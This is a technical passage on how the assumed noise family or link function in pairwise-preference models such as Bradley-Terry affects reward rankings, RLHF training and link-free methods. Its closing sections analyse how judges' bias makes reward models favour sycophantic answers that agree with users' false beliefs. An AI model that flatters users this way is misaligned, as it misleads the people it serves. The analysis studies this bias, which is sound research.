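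When only some pairs are compared, assuming the wrong noise family can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose judges compare only three pairs among answers A, B, C and D, and their noise difference is Laplace. They prefer A to C 80% of the time, C to D 80% and B to D 93%. By the Laplace combination rule, A would beat D 92% of the time, so B is slightly better than A and would win 56% of their direct comparisons. The Gaussian fit reproduces all three observed rates but ranks A above B, placing A 1.68 spreads above D and B only 1.48. Bradley-Terry also ranks A above B, because two steps of 80% combine to 94.1% under the logistic link, which is more than B's 93%.

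Collecting more labels on those three pairs would never reveal the error, but comparing A with B directly would. A chatbot leaderboard could have the same weakness if some chatbots are compared mostly with close rivals and others mostly with weak ones. In this example, only fairly close answers could be ranked in the wrong order. If B beat D 96% of the time, B would rank first under all four links.

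### From rewards to a trained model

A developer who samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward uses only the order of the rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for how this selection changes the frequency of any behaviour. The formula depends on the reward only through each answer's rank among the answers the model could write, so any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the result unchanged.

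Picking the best of several answers requires only that they be ranked correctly, and Sun and colleagues base their case for classifiers on this fact. They call a training objective order-consistent if it targets only the correct ranking, and they show that both classifiers and Bradley-Terry meet this definition. In over 12,000 runs with six base language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise, they found classifiers a workable alternative to Bradley-Terry. For a developer who only picks the best answer, the choice of noise family therefore mostly affects statistical efficiency.

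Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the sizes of the gaps, because its ideal model weights each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward in spreads. With β = 0.5 and a pair that splits 99–1, the ideal model multiplies the reference odds of the better answer by about 105 if the developer uses the Gaussian link to convert the split into a gap, and by about 250 with the Laplace link.

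This makes little difference if the reference model already writes the better answer half the time, since the trained model then writes it more than 99% of the time under either reading. But if the reference model chooses between these two answers and writes the better one only 1% of the time, training raises this to 51% under the Gaussian reading and 72% under the Laplace reading. For a 60–40 split, the Gaussian reading instead gives the larger increase, raising the odds by a factor of 1.66, compared with 1.37 under the Laplace reading.

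Part of the error disappears if the developer sets a budget for the KL divergence instead of fixing β. Kallus (2025) uses such a budget in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* to make the overall scale of the rewards irrelevant. In the example with evenly spaced answers, raising β from 0.5 to 0.59 offsets the 18% error in the Gaussian gaps. Developers who tune β by watching the KL divergence may correct the scale without knowing that it was wrong. Tuning β cannot correct the error in the example with unevenly spaced answers, because the ratio between the gaps is wrong there.

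### Experiments with a wrong link

In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, on comparisons between pairs of runs. A simulated judge preferred the better run with a probability that followed either a logistic curve or a straight line capped at 0 and 1. The straight line corresponds to a uniform noise difference. Three of the methods assumed logistic noise in both cases.

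Sign-SZPO, the method the paper proposes, assumes no link. It randomly changes the robot's control network and asks the judge to compare a run from before the change with one from after. It then moves the network's parameters a set distance, towards the change if the judge preferred the run from after it and away from the change otherwise. An earlier method, ZPG, makes the same random changes but inverts the logistic link to estimate how much better one run was, and scales the step accordingly. The table shows the average final return over 50 random seeds.

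| Method | Assumed link | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | None | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | Logistic | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | None | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | Logistic | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Logistic | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

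ZPG was slightly ahead when it assumed the right link function but clearly behind when it assumed the wrong one. Zhang and Ying say that a wrong link leaves the direction of ZPG's steps correct but distorts their size, as if the learning rate varied uncontrollably. This would explain why ZPG still beat the other baselines by a wide margin.

The numbers are a poor measure of how much a wrong link reduces performance, though. The evolution strategy, which keeps whichever version the judge prefers and assumes no link, lost 22% on Hopper under the linear judge, while ZPG lost 8%. Changing the judge evidently affects learning in other ways, perhaps because the two judges' labels carry different amounts of information. Each update also used a single label, which gives an observed rate of 0 or 1. No link can recover a graded size from that, so it is unclear how much of ZPG's loss comes from misjudged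 sizes. The finding that Sign-SZPO did about equally well with both judges is better supported.

Kallus compared DPO with three methods that treat the link as unknown. The simulated judge's link was an equal mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other shifted right by s. A logistic judge who gives the first answer a bonus of s would produce this curve if the order of the answers were random. The link is logistic when s = 0. When s = 1.5 it is nearly flat in the middle, so the judge prefers the better answer only 56% of the time at a gap of 1, but 94% of the time at a gap of 2.

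In a simulation with ten actions and 1,000 labels, repeated 1,000 times, all the methods did well at s = 0. DPO got worse as s grew, while the best link-free method stayed ahead throughout. Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 pairs of its own answers, using a separate reward model as the true reward. Over four repetitions, DPO again fell behind as s grew, but two of the three link-free methods were noisy and unstable. Neither the Gaussian nor the Laplace link has a flat stretch in the middle, so both are much closer to the logistic than the curves that hurt DPO most. The experiments show that DPO can fail under a badly wrong link, but they provide little evidence about the effect of confusing the three standard families.

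Assuming a roughly correct link function can work better than assuming none. Arya and Ong (2026), in *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses between two actions and sees only the reward of the chosen one. Each action has a score, and the average reward is an unknown increasing function of that score, called the link, so the action with the higher score is always best. In their simulations, a learner that assumed a logistic link lost less reward than one that assumed no particular link when the true link was logistic or close to it, but lost more when the true link was further from logistic.

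The link-free learner's performance still depended on the unknown function. When the two actions' scoring rules were very similar, some increasing functions made its updates move it away from the correct rule. These rewards are not preference labels, but the same trade-off probably applies to noise families. Since a rescaled logistic curve stays close to both the Gaussian and the Laplace link, Bradley-Terry is probably roughly right for either.

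### What link-free methods give up

An analyst who doesn't know the link can still learn more from labels than the order of the rewards. If the same link applies to every pair, equal preference rates mean equal reward gaps. Suppose judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 92% of the time. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. Any other pair that splits 92–8 must also have this double gap. With enough overlapping comparisons, the analyst can work out both the whole link and the rewards, except for the unit.

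One of Kallus's methods uses this idea by ranking gaps instead of answers. It takes two labelled pairs at a time, adds the log-ratio differences that DPO would use for each, and applies the logistic loss to the sum. An ideal version, which maximises a ranking score directly, does not depend on the link. The trainable version replaces that score with the logistic loss, and in the simulation it tolerated only moderate departures from a logistic judge.

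For one fairly complex class of models, Kallus's error bound shrinks more slowly for the ideal ranking method than for a method that estimates the link. Ignoring logarithms, the rates are n^(−1/12) and n^(−1/4) respectively, where n is the number of labels. Halving the bound would therefore take 4,096 times as many labels with the ranking method and 16 times as many with the link-estimating method. These are upper limits on the error, so the real difference may be smaller. The link-estimating method also has a weakness, since its loss is the same if every reward changes sign. Kallus corrects this after fitting by checking whether the fitted gaps correlate positively with the labels.

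Methods that use only the sign of a gap assume even less. Each pair can have its own noise distribution, provided the better answer wins more than half the time. This covers judges who find some pairs harder than others, which a single unknown link does not. But these methods usually cannot recover the sizes of the gaps, because majorities, like error-free labels, show only the order. Even when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the classic sign-only estimator has an error of order n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) when the link is known.

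Learning only from the sign of each comparison can also fail when the goal is a better average. Sign-SZPO is meant to improve a robot's average return, but a change that makes most runs slightly worse and a few much better can raise the average and lose the majority vote. Zhang and Ying's proof addresses this by having the judge compare batches of runs, though they acknowledge that people may not be able to add up the value of a large batch. The noise family also affects how many comparisons their guarantee requires per update, because that number grows with the inverse square of the link's slope at zero. At equal spread, the guarantee requires about 3.1 times as many comparisons with Gaussian noise as with Laplace.

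When judges have different tastes, majority votes can work better than a fitted Bradley-Terry model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, replace the logistic loss with a loss that counts wrongly predicted choices. In simulations with artificial personas, this reduced the error in the direction of the estimated average reward by nearly 35% and the share of comparisons that contradicted the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. The method doesn't need a record of who made each label, but it does need assumptions about how tastes vary, because the majority and the average can disagree, as they did about mentioning the grant for low-income students.

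### A cycle that no noise family explains

Shapira and colleagues use an extreme case of misspecification in their analysis of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false beliefs. To measure the judges' bias, they take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, apply F⁻¹ to the rate at which judges prefer the agreeing answer, and average the results. If the labels follow the link F, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when this measure is positive. The choice of noise family can change the measure's sign, as it did in the earlier example of one 99% win and twelve 60–40 losses.

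But their counterexample has a different cause. Answers a and b agree with the user's mistake, while c and d correct it. The untrained model produces the four answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which also determine how often each pair appears in the data. The fitted rates come from Bradley-Terry rewards of −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281.

| Comparison | True rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
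| b over a | 0.509 | 0.574 |
| c over a | 0.586 | 0.603 |
| d over a | 0.874 | 0.498 |
| c over b | 0.644 | 0.530 |
| b over d | 0.980 | 0.576 |
| d over c | 0.944 | 0.395 |

The bias measure is 0.316 in favour of agreement, but the average fitted reward is 0.066 lower for agreeing answers than for corrections. Shapira and colleagues point out that the log-odds do not add up as Bradley-Terry requires. The preferences also contain a cycle: d beats c, c beats b, and b beats d. A single reward for each answer cannot produce a cycle under any symmetric noise, so changing the noise family would not fix the misfit. With the Gaussian link, the two measures still have opposite signs. The bias is 0.12 spreads towards agreement, and the average fitted reward is about 0.04 spreads lower for agreeing answers.

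The fit even ranks c first and d last, although d beats c 94% of the time. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) found more generally that fitted models of this type do not always follow the majority. Here, much of the result is due to how often each pair is compared. About 47% of the labels compare b with c and only 9% compare c with d, so a large error on c and d has a limited effect on the overall fit.

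For milder errors, Shapira and colleagues prove that the average fitted reward still favours agreement if the bias measure exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error in the fitted rates for pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, and all the true and fitted rates for these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the counterexample ε is 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the bias would have to exceed 8.8 for this guarantee to apply. By contrast, fitting Bradley-Terry to Laplace labels that split 80–20, 80–20 and 92–8 gives rates that are wrong by about 1.2 percentage points. Errors of that size on rates between 7% and 93% give a threshold of about 0.2, which corresponds to a preference of 55%, so a wrong noise family of this kind could reverse only a weak bias.

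Representing a cycle takes more than one number per answer. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) give each answer several scores, make a noisy comparison on each score, and choose the answer that wins the majority. With three scores per answer, their model can reproduce any preference rates among three answers, as well as cycles of any length. But they prove that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce a cycle, so a model that allows cycles can't have the convex loss that makes the standard links easy to fit. Reinforcement learning would also need a rule for combining the three scores into a single reward.
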